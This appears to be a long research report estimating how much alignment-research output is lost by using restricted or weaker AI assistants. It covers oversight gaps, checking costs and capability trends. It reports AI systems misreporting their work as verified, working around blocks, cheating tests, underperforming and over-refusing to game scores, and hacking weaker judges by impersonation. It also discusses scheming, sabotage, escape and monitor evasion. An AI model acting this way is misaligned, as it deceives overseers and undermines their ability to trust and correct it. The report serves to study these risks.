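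However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. Researchers who had seen those results could have revised their ideas and tried again.

In Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20%. This comparison also overstates the difference, because the 85% is an average of the final results of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the human ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one.

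Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When a problem has a reliable score, the number of attempts seems to matter more than the first idea. That would put a question-answering model at a disadvantage even if its ideas were as good, because it would get far fewer attempts.

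### Sonnet 5 and the early version of Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, as measured by Petri audits. It could write training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which it built from simple templates and public datasets.

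This is good evidence that a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment training on a stronger one when it has a score to improve. It is weaker evidence that Sonnet 5 nearly matched Anthropic's own alignment work, because Sonnet 5 chose its best solution using the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to report the result. Anthropic's training also has to address problems that the audit leaves out. Anthropic (2026) cautions that the finding covers only the ten failures and does not directly apply to overall alignment.

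Sonnet 5 was also not a restricted assistant, since it worked as an agent for the whole 60 hours and the experiment did not remove any of its knowledge. A model with the same general ability could do much worse if it were filtered or limited to answering questions. The two-point gap is small, and a developer that wants a clearly safer assistant may have to use one that is much further behind.

We can't calculate an output loss from this test, because nobody ran a stronger assistant on the same early version. A team using Sonnet 5, which took 60 hours to reach 65%, would have lost half of its output on this task if the released Opus 4.8 needed only 30 hours, and nothing if Opus 4.8 also needed 60. A developer with access to both models could run the comparison in less than a week.

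The ban on new training methods may have held Sonnet 5 back. In a separate experiment on sycophancy in a small model, agents that had to use ordinary supervised training closed at most 4.5% of the gap, although they could create any data they liked. Agents that could also choose the training method closed 26.4%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, but the difference is large.

### How far these results can be trusted

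Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and audits are only stand-ins for how a model behaves when people use it. Their experiments show that an agent can improve a score without making the model much safer. When they scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark (a test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method widened the gap by 12% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed 2% of it on a third.

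In another experiment, agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt got more than twice the score of the eventual winner, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. Researchers had anticipated this shortcut and written a check for it. When a weaker assistant works on a stronger model, somebody will need to anticipate shortcuts and write checks for them just as much.

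Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer that fixes a model's dishonesty and then trains it for long coding jobs might have to fix the dishonesty again. Each of their attempts on a small model took about half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and an assistant could try far fewer fixes for those. Methods can also fail to carry over to a production model at all, as happened with the April 2026 method that Anthropic tried on one.

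### Why much safety research may run on small models

Alignment researchers don't always have to experiment on the strongest model. In the 2025 post *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, Greenblatt argues that a shortage of computing power could push a large part of safety research onto weaker models.

Researchers already use small models because they are cheaper and more convenient. Human researchers' time currently limits most safety work. Once AIs do most of that work, computing power for experiments becomes scarcer than labour, so it makes sense to spend more labour on designing experiments that need less computing power.

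Greenblatt gives an example measured in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of a model, which produces one token when the model is writing. In the example, an experiment takes 1 million forward passes, and the AI researcher that sets it up uses only 1,000. The AI researcher could instead spend ten times as much effort finding an equally useful experiment on a model that takes a hundredth as much compute to run. The third row of the table adds an invented case, in which a weaker assistant needs five times as many passes to design the small experiment.

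| Cost in forward passes of the large model | AI labour | Experiment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on the large model | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Experiment on the small model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Experiment on the small model, weaker assistant | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |

The small experiment is about 50 times cheaper, and still 17 times cheaper with the weaker assistant. Greenblatt adds that real trade-offs won't be this clear-cut, and that extra labour can't recover everything a larger experiment would have shown.

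If he is right, a restricted assistant would spend much of its time on models weaker than itself, as Opus 4.8 did in the main part of the August study. But by the same arithmetic, the assistant's quality would matter more. A weaker assistant that uses five times as much labour raises the total cost of the large experiment by only 0.4%, but it triples the cost of the small one, where labour would otherwise be half of the bill.

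Greenblatt's other reason is that the models researchers can trust not to be scheming may be well behind the frontier. Researchers need such models to test methods for detecting misalignment. They can train bad behaviour into one copy of a model and see whether the method distinguishes it from an ordinary copy, but the test doesn't work if the ordinary copy is already scheming. Greenblatt expects the best trusted models to be much more capable than the models of 2025, but thinks it plausible that they won't be.

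### The case for working with frontier models

Some AI companies hold that safety research needs the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason for the company's existence, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that year that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Dangerous behaviour such as skilled deception may not appear in weaker models, and some safety methods may only work on strong ones. A team also learns little from testing its safeguards against a model too weak to get around them.

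Greenblatt mostly agrees that research on today's models is much less valuable than research on more capable future models, but he offers his argument as an exception.

How much a team needs frontier models also depends on its subject. Researchers can prove a theorem about oversight without studying any model, and they can learn a lot about how networks represent facts by studying a small one. But a team that wants to know whether its developer's newest model will sabotage code has to test that model.

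But these arguments are mainly about which model a team studies, and restricting the assistant doesn't have to limit that choice. Sonnet 5 ran its experiments on a model stronger than itself. A developer could study its newest model in a sealed environment and have a weaker assistant write the tests, run them and train the fixes. The case for frontier models counts against a restricted assistant only when the assistant has to understand what the stronger model is doing.

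### Judging a model that is better at the task

Without a benchmark, someone has to read the stronger model's work and decide whether it is right. Reading the reasoning can make a weaker judge less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten models as judges of factual answers, with and without the reasoning. In one set, 23% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 58% of them when it saw the answers alone and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% without the reasoning and 19% with it, and its verdicts became more accurate.

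Tu and colleagues found that every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers after reading reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, the most capable of the models that wrote the answers.

The problem gets worse when a developer trains the stronger model on the judge's verdicts, because the model learns what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. When the team weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner.

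Kenton and colleagues then had a second copy of the stronger model criticise each answer before the judge decided. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with this form of debate. The table gives each version's best accuracy on new problems.

| Training signal | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The debate recovered 45% of the difference between the first and last rows. Adding a rebuttal partly made up for using an even weaker judge. The method suits a restricted assistant because the assistant only has to judge, while the stronger model does the hard work of finding mistakes. However, training took longer, and without a word limit the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length. Nobody knows whether the method works for research that, unlike mathematics, doesn't have right answers.

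### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the gap itself. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

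They then estimated how skill in each game changes with general ability, as measured by ratings from a public chatbot ranking. The next table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when its general rating is 400 points below its opponent's.

| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
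| Stopping an AI from escaping in a war game | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. All four figures also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time give a 51% chance of success overall.

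These are estimates from simple games between models that are now old, and the opponents misbehaved only because they were instructed to. We also can't convert the two-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 into these ratings, though it probably corresponds to far less than 400 points. Two other papers report trends in the same direction. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that weak models improved a stronger model's alignment more when the two were close in size. In *FormalJudge* (2026), ordinary AI judges became worse at spotting deception as the agents they watched became larger.

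A judge's quality may matter more than the gap in ability between it and the model it judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school mathematics under judges of different sizes. The more accurate judges were fooled less by the end. In two comparisons chosen beforehand, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger advantage protected the judge. But only one judge was smaller than its model, and it was about as good at mathematics, so Wang hardly tested weaker overseers. A developer should measure how accurately its assistant judges problems with known answers, rather than infer this from the gap in general ability.

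An assistant can also do better than its size suggests. *FormalJudge* includes a method in which software verifies precise logical statements about what an agent did. With this method, accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, and a judge with 7 billion parameters did well on agents with 72 billion. More thinking time may help too. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, tied for first among five supervisors at stopping agents before they did damage. At each check, it wrote more than eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. However, all the failures came from the weakest agents in the test, so the supervisors did not have to follow work beyond their own ability.

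The full model is an imperfect judge too. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best judge of research agents, GPT-5.3-codex, caught 54.5% of the errors the researchers had planted in the agents' use of tools and 47.5% of those in their reports. Replacing such a judge with a weaker one therefore loses less than it would if the stronger judge caught every error.

### Dividing the work

The evidence suggests that a weaker assistant should do the tasks in the upper rows of the table, and that people or a closely supervised stronger model should do the rest.

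| Task on a stronger model | What to expect from a weaker assistant |
|---|---|
| Training fixes for failures with several good tests | Good results if the gap is small, as with Sonnet 5 |
| Writing tools and running standard tests | Good results, since most mistakes show up when the code runs |
| Designing and running experiments on small models | Good results, but poor designs waste computing power |
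| Judging work that software can partly verify | Often reliable |
| Judging reasoning that it can't follow | Poor results, and worse if the stronger model trains on its verdicts |
| Finding failures that nobody has measured | Unknown, and probably poor |

The last row is the most worrying because the August study provides the least evidence about it. Its agents needed benchmarks to improve, and no benchmark exists for a new failure. Chen and colleagues point out that a problem may be too minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test for it, but become dangerous in later models. A weaker assistant may not think of something that only a more capable model would do, or may not recognise it in a transcript.

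It is less clear that the full model would do better. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on Jan Leike's blog, suggests that automation could stall on fuzzy tasks, such as those that require research taste, because nobody knows how to evaluate them reliably, though developers could probably create training data for taste. A scheming full model would also have a reason not to report failures it found in itself or its successor.

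For now, the measured loss from going without help on ideas and design is fairly small, because even the full model makes that work only 1.3 times as fast. If a weaker assistant gave no help there but matched the full model at engineering, reading and writing, the invented team's project would take 52.5 hours instead of 47.9, a 9% loss of output.

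## Counting the cost of checking and trusting the work

All the estimates so far use the same 15 hours of checking for the invented team, whichever assistant it uses, which is convenient but probably wrong. A safety team can't use an experiment that an agent finishes overnight until somebody has good reason to believe the result. Checking time is the time that people or other models spend establishing this. A faster assistant can deliver less research than a slower one if its work takes much longer to check.

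### How much extra checking cancels the full model's advantage

With the full model, the team's project takes 47.9 hours, with 15 hours of checking and 32.9 hours of other work. With the question-answering model it takes 62.9 hours, because engineering takes 25 hours instead of 10.

Suppose that the full model's work needs twice as much checking, 30 hours instead of 15. The project then takes 62.9 hours with the full model too, and its multiplier falls from 2.09 to 1.59, exactly that of the question-answering model. The 15 hours it saves on engineering all go into extra checking. More generally, a full model and a restricted assistant are equally useful when:

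extra checking the full model needs = hours the full model saves on everything else

The table applies this to four restricted assistants from earlier examples, assuming that their own work still needs 15 hours of checking.

| Restricted assistant | Hours the full model saves on other work | Extra checking that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly filtered | 1.1 | 7% |
| Agent that needs approval for each experiment | 2.5 | 17% |
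| Engineering help only | 12.1 | 81% |
| Question-answering | 15 | 100% |

Checking therefore matters most when the two assistants are close. An extra hour or so spent checking the other model's work would make the lightly filtered model the better choice.

The Cobb-Douglas formula instead implies that the full model's checking would have to take 21 times as long before the question-answering model caught up, because the formula lets a team make up for slow checking with more engineering. But more engineering can't make up for having no reason to believe the results, so fixed proportions are the better assumption here.

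Work that fails the check has a similar effect. If the team had to discard 24% of the projects it did with the full model and none of those it did with the question-answering model, it would again get the same output from both.

### Mistakes in everyday use

The Mythos 5 system card has the best public evidence on how often a full model's reports are wrong. Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for clear problems, then grouped what it found.

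| Problem | Uses out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

If these groups don't overlap, they add up to 73 uses, or 8% of the total. In one case, Claude edited a workflow for reporting revenue, ran several partial checks, and told the user that it had verified the change "end-to-end". Claude had never run the workflow, which failed when the user ran it straight away.

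Similar problems occur in safety work. An engineer asked Claude to translate safety test prompts into six languages. Claude said that night's run had verified its code, but it had changed the code after the run, and the engineer had to push it to run the final version. Anthropic counts this session as largely successful and chose it because its value was near the median.

Mistakes like these are easy to catch once somebody looks, but researchers don't know in advance which uses contain one. A researcher would have to check about 22 uses to find each unverified guess, so if a check takes five minutes, finding one takes nearly two hours. Checking is still worthwhile if the guess would otherwise waste more time than that, as it easily could if the researcher built a week of experiments on it.

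The risk also grows with the length of a project. Unverified guesses and false reports of finished work together affect 57 of the 886 uses, or 6.4%. If a research result depends on 20 uses, and mistakes occur independently, the chance that at least one has either problem is about 74%.

The true rate of mistakes is probably higher. Claude was looking for problems that were unambiguous or that would surprise or concern colleagues, so it would have passed over subtle errors of reasoning. Anthropic also published no comparable figures for a weaker model, so we can't tell from the sample whether a restricted assistant would do better or worse.

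### Cheating

Cheating seems to be rarer. Because Claude had cheated in earlier research, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the August study on fixing alignment failures. Opus 4.8 found cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%.

The rate of cheating depends heavily on the task, so a team can't assume it will always be 2.4%. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Some alignment problems may also be impossible for an agent to solve. If cheating raises an attempt's score and a team keeps only its highest-scoring attempts, more than 2.4% of the attempts it keeps will be cheats.

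Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models. Mythos 5's reasoning is already somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. If written reasoning becomes an unreliable sign of cheating, reviewers will have to spend more time checking the code and data.

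### Reading a whole research project

Checking a complete piece of research takes far longer than checking a single session. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the kind of data given to a model that works on tables has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPU credits. The original authors, who had worked for months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

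The agents did all the engineering without help, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when early tests went badly. Those tests were too small to be conclusive, but the agents presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. A reviewer has to know the field to see how weak that inference is.

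The agents' writing made the reviewers' job harder. One reviewer called it "dense and heavily hedged", even though Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a more readable version.

Grading took days of expert time, which is one reason the study covers only two papers. A few days is short compared with the months people would need to do the research. The larger burden is reviewing papers that turn out to be unusable. If each review took two days and one paper in five passed, reviewers would spend ten days reviewing for every usable paper.

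AI reviewers did some of the checking. Each agent sent its drafts to a separate subagent that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it mixed the fatal ones with many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside review tool that was more lenient than the other reviewers. A reviewer that rejects every paper doesn't save anyone time, and because both papers deserved rejection, the study can't show whether the AI reviews could distinguish good research from bad.

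The human graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a very small sample. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all the same failures occurred.

### Newer models and the point where checking stops

Models released since then still need checking. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how well models do Epoch AI's ordinary work. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

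That does not mean they saved 65% of the labour, because Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. If an alignment team made this mistake when testing for dangerous abilities, it could conclude that a model was safer than it is.

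In Hong's November test of newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which makes them poorly suited to checking their own research.

Drawing basic charts no longer needs much checking. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This suggests that the amount of checking needed falls in jumps. People have to check everything a model does while it fails often, but once it becomes reliable enough at some task, they can check a sample or stop.

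The full model should usually become reliable enough to need less checking before a restricted one does. If the full model let the invented team cut 5 of its 15 hours of checking, and the question-answering model did not, the output loss from using the question-answering model would rise from 24% to 32%.

Reviewers could take longer to find mistakes even when there are fewer of them. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, concludes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Reviewers will probably also find them harder to look for.

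### How honest research can add up to a false conclusion

A developer can check every study carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if no assistant sabotages the work.

Their argument is about what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the developer's next model is not scheming. To produce one, researchers have to judge how informative each experiment is and then combine many such judgements. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in them. If people train an assistant on these flawed judgements, its remaining mistakes will mostly be ones people don't notice.

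In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and the theory of relativity forced them to. A developer can't rely on the same process if its mistake leads it to deploy a scheming model.

Errors that several studies share make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rest on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming before anyone studies it, and each study would miss scheming half the time. If the studies err independently, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is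 false, in which case all ten studies would miss the scheming. The same ten results then leave a 2.5% chance, about 100 times higher. Ten more reassuring studies based on the same theory would reduce it only to 2.4%.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because copies of a model share weights and training data, and because reviewers may have to rush through far more work. They have not measured this, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The experts who graded the two rejected papers had no trouble catching the errors in them.

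If the argument is right, the number of studies a team completes is a poor measure of how much it has learned about a model's safety. A full model that doubles the number of studies may barely improve the assessment if they all share a weakness. In that case, a developer using a restricted assistant would lose proportionally less assurance than output. One check by a model with different training may add more assurance than several checks by copies of the same model.

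Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to leave people with much less research to read and check. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work had found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these alone, and its success would provide the score. This is only a proposal for future research.

### Which restrictions save checking

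Developers check an assistant's work for honest mistakes, which any assistant makes, and for cheating or sabotage. A restriction can reduce one kind of checking and increase the other, so a restricted assistant may not need less checking overall, even if it can do less harm.

| Restriction | Checks for honest mistakes | Checks for cheating and sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out a dangerous subject | More, on work near that subject | About the same |
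| Filtering out details of tests and monitors | About the same | Probably fewer |
| Removing autonomy | Fewer false reports, but more untested guesses | Fewer |
| Blocking requests, with a weaker fallback | More, when the fallback answers | About the same |
| Using a weaker model for everything | More | Fewer, if the developer trusts it not to scheme |

Removing autonomy seems the restriction most likely to reduce checking. A person who runs the code knows whether it ran, and a model without tools can't work around a block. False reports of finished work and attempts to get around a block made up 25 of the 73 problems in Anthropic's sample. If removing them cut the invented team's checking by a third, the output it loses by using the question-answering model would fall from 24% to 17%. But unverified guesses were the largest group, and a model that can't test its guesses would probably make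 more of them.

Filtering out a subject such as biology is unlikely to reduce the amount of checking, because somebody still has to notice honest errors such as the one about botulism. Filtering out the details of a developer's tests and monitors should make evasion harder, so it could make some checks for sabotage unnecessary.

A weaker model will probably make more honest mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges rated 15.8% of Fable 5's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a professional's, compared with 8.3% for its fallback, Opus 4.8. At those rates, a client would need to review about six pieces of work from Fable 5 to find an acceptable one, and about 12 from Opus 4.8.

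Suppose an assistant makes the invented team's engineering 4 times as fast instead of 5, which reduces the team's output by 5%. If checking time also rose in proportion to the freelance figures, from 15 hours to 28.6, the loss would be 25%. This is probably too pessimistic for research, because the freelance projects include animation and architecture, and a researcher can often repair flawed work instead of rejecting it.

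The result reverses if the full model needs heavy checks for sabotage. If reviewers spent 15 extra hours reading the full model's code line by line for hidden flaws, but trusted the weaker model enough to skip this step, the team would produce 25% more research with the weaker model.

So far, though, most of the known problems are honest mistakes or careless claims. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos 5's early internal use found no overtly malicious actions and no deliberate underperformance on tests. Less reassuringly, when outside testers started the model partway through an attempt to compromise research, it continued more often than earlier models had. Anthropic doesn't consider this actively dangerous, because the model hadn't started the attempt itself. But a competent saboteur would try to avoid being caught in samples like these, so a developer might reasonably run the extra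 checks anyway.

Confining an assistant to work that software can verify could save far more checking. If it writes proofs in a language that a computer can check, people only have to confirm that it proved the right statement. But the saving comes from the type of work, so the team could also get it by asking the full model for proofs in the same language.

None of these studies timed people checking the same task done by a full model and by a restricted one. A developer that randomly assigns tasks to the two assistants to measure output loss could also measure checking time. It would plant known errors in the results and hide from reviewers which assistant had done the work. The reviewers would log their hours, including time spent on fixes and on work they rejected. The developer would also have to count the planted errors that reviewers missed, because a quick review that misses half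 of them has not saved anything.

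## Projecting the gap as unrestricted models improve

The estimates of lost output so far compare a restricted assistant with the full model at a single point in time. Developers now release a better full model every few months, so the loss can grow even if the restricted assistant stays the same.

### A fixed assistant stays useful but falls behind

The research multiplier compares research done with an assistant to research done without AI, so it need not fall over time if the assistant stays the same. If the hypothetical team's work also stays the same, a project that takes 100 hours without AI will still take 62.9 hours with the question-answering model two years from now. But the question-answering model's output relative to the newest full model falls every time the full model improves.

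The table holds the question-answering model fixed and lets the full model's speedups rise by invented amounts. Checking takes 15 hours throughout.

| Invented example | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's speedup on engineering | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full model's speedup on ideas and design | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Full model's speedup on reading and writing | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
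| Full model's research multiplier | 2.09 | 2.60 | 3.08 |
| Question-answering model's research multiplier | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Fixed assistant's share of the full model's output | 76% | 61% | 52% |
| Output loss | 24% | 39% | 48% |

After two years, the team loses twice as much research to the restriction as it does now. The restricted assistant is still worth having, because the team would produce 37% less without AI.

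The full model becomes four times as fast at engineering over the two years, but its multiplier rises by less than half, mainly because of checking, which takes up 31% of the project with today's full model and 46% with the model two years later. Even if the full model did all the other work instantly, the 15 hours of checking would remain, and the fixed assistant would still deliver 24% of the full model's output. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, which lets the team make up for slow checking with more engineering, the output loss grows much faster, from 37% to 59% and then 73%.

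### What happens if AI speeds up checking too

Suppose the full model also halves checking time after one year and halves it again after the second. The effect on the gap depends on whose work benefits.

| Invented example: output loss | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 15 hours with either assistant | 39% | 48% |
| Checking gets faster for both assistants' work | 44% | 59% |
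| Checking gets faster only for the full model's work | 51% | 66% |

In the middle row, a developer lets its newest model check the restricted assistant's research. This helps the restricted assistant, but the gap still widens more than it would with slow checking, because checking no longer limits the full model. A developer that restricted its assistant for fear of sabotage may also not trust its newest model to check research, and would then be in the last row.

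Some parts of checking will probably speed up before others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced results about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. Deciding whether a result means what its author thinks is harder to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments in November 2026.

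### How fast full models are improving

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, almost exactly on the trend.

At this rate, the two-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in the August study is less than two months of progress. If a developer never updated an assistant that started two points behind its full model, the gap would be about 16 points after a year. Sonnet 5's good results on a slightly stronger model are weak evidence of how well an assistant would do with a gap that large.

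Public scores probably understate how quickly an AI company's own staff would see a fixed assistant fall behind. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, which uses a different scale, Fable 5 scored 169.9 and Fable 5.2, released less than six months later, scored 179.4, a rate of at least 19 points a year. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that an unreleased model from November scored 186.3. That unreleased model is the full model for Anthropic's alignment team, so a comparison with Fable 5.2 would miss almost seven points of the gap.

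METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. If an AI has a "50% time horizon" of two hours, METR predicts it will succeed half the time on two-hour tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Task length would grow about tenfold in a year at the newer rate and about sevenfold at the older one.

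A tenfold increase in task length doesn't make researchers ten times as fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses well-specified tasks and compares the AI with someone new to the project, who is slower than an experienced employee. Progress also looks much slower on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

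METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring a fixed assistant's decline. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A team that had kept the older model would therefore have lost about 45% of its output on this task after four months.

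The task was pure engineering with a single number to improve, the kind of work where AI is improving fastest, so the loss across a whole project would be smaller. The pilot does suggest that the invented team's engineering speedup could more than double in a year. But if the speedup tripled each year instead of doubling, the output loss after two years would rise only from 48% to 51%, because engineering would already take so little of the team's time with the full model.

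Progress on ideas matters more. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a central task in alignment research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. If the full model's speedup on ideas and design stayed at 1.3, the output loss from using the fixed assistant would be 40% after two years.

### Algorithmic progress and what a new restricted model inherits

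A fixed assistant may fall behind faster than developers can buy chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, which means getting more from the same amount of computation. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the best available, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single training run, although it would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments.

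If he is right, a fixed assistant would keep falling behind even if a shortage of chips or a legal limit stopped training runs from growing. The same progress helps a new restricted model catch up, since better training methods work on filtered data too.

To get most of the benefit, though, the developer would have to keep filtering its newest data instead of filtering once and reusing the result for years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

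Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses (a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. A developer could similarly keep a filtered pretrained model and partly update it with newer post-training.

Using an old pre-trained model would have worked better in 2024 than it would now, because an old model now misses more of each year's progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

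### Restrictions that move up with each generation

An assistant stops improving once its developer freezes it, but if the developer instead applies the same restriction to each new full model, the output loss may grow slowly or even shrink. The next table uses the full model's speedups from the first table. "Updated" means the developer makes a new restricted version each year.

| Invented example: output loss | Now | After one year | After two years |
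|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering, frozen | 24% | 39% | 48% |
| Question-answering, updated | 24% | 34% | 41% |
| Lightly filtered, frozen | 2% | 21% | 34% |
| Lightly filtered, updated | 2% | 1% | 1% |
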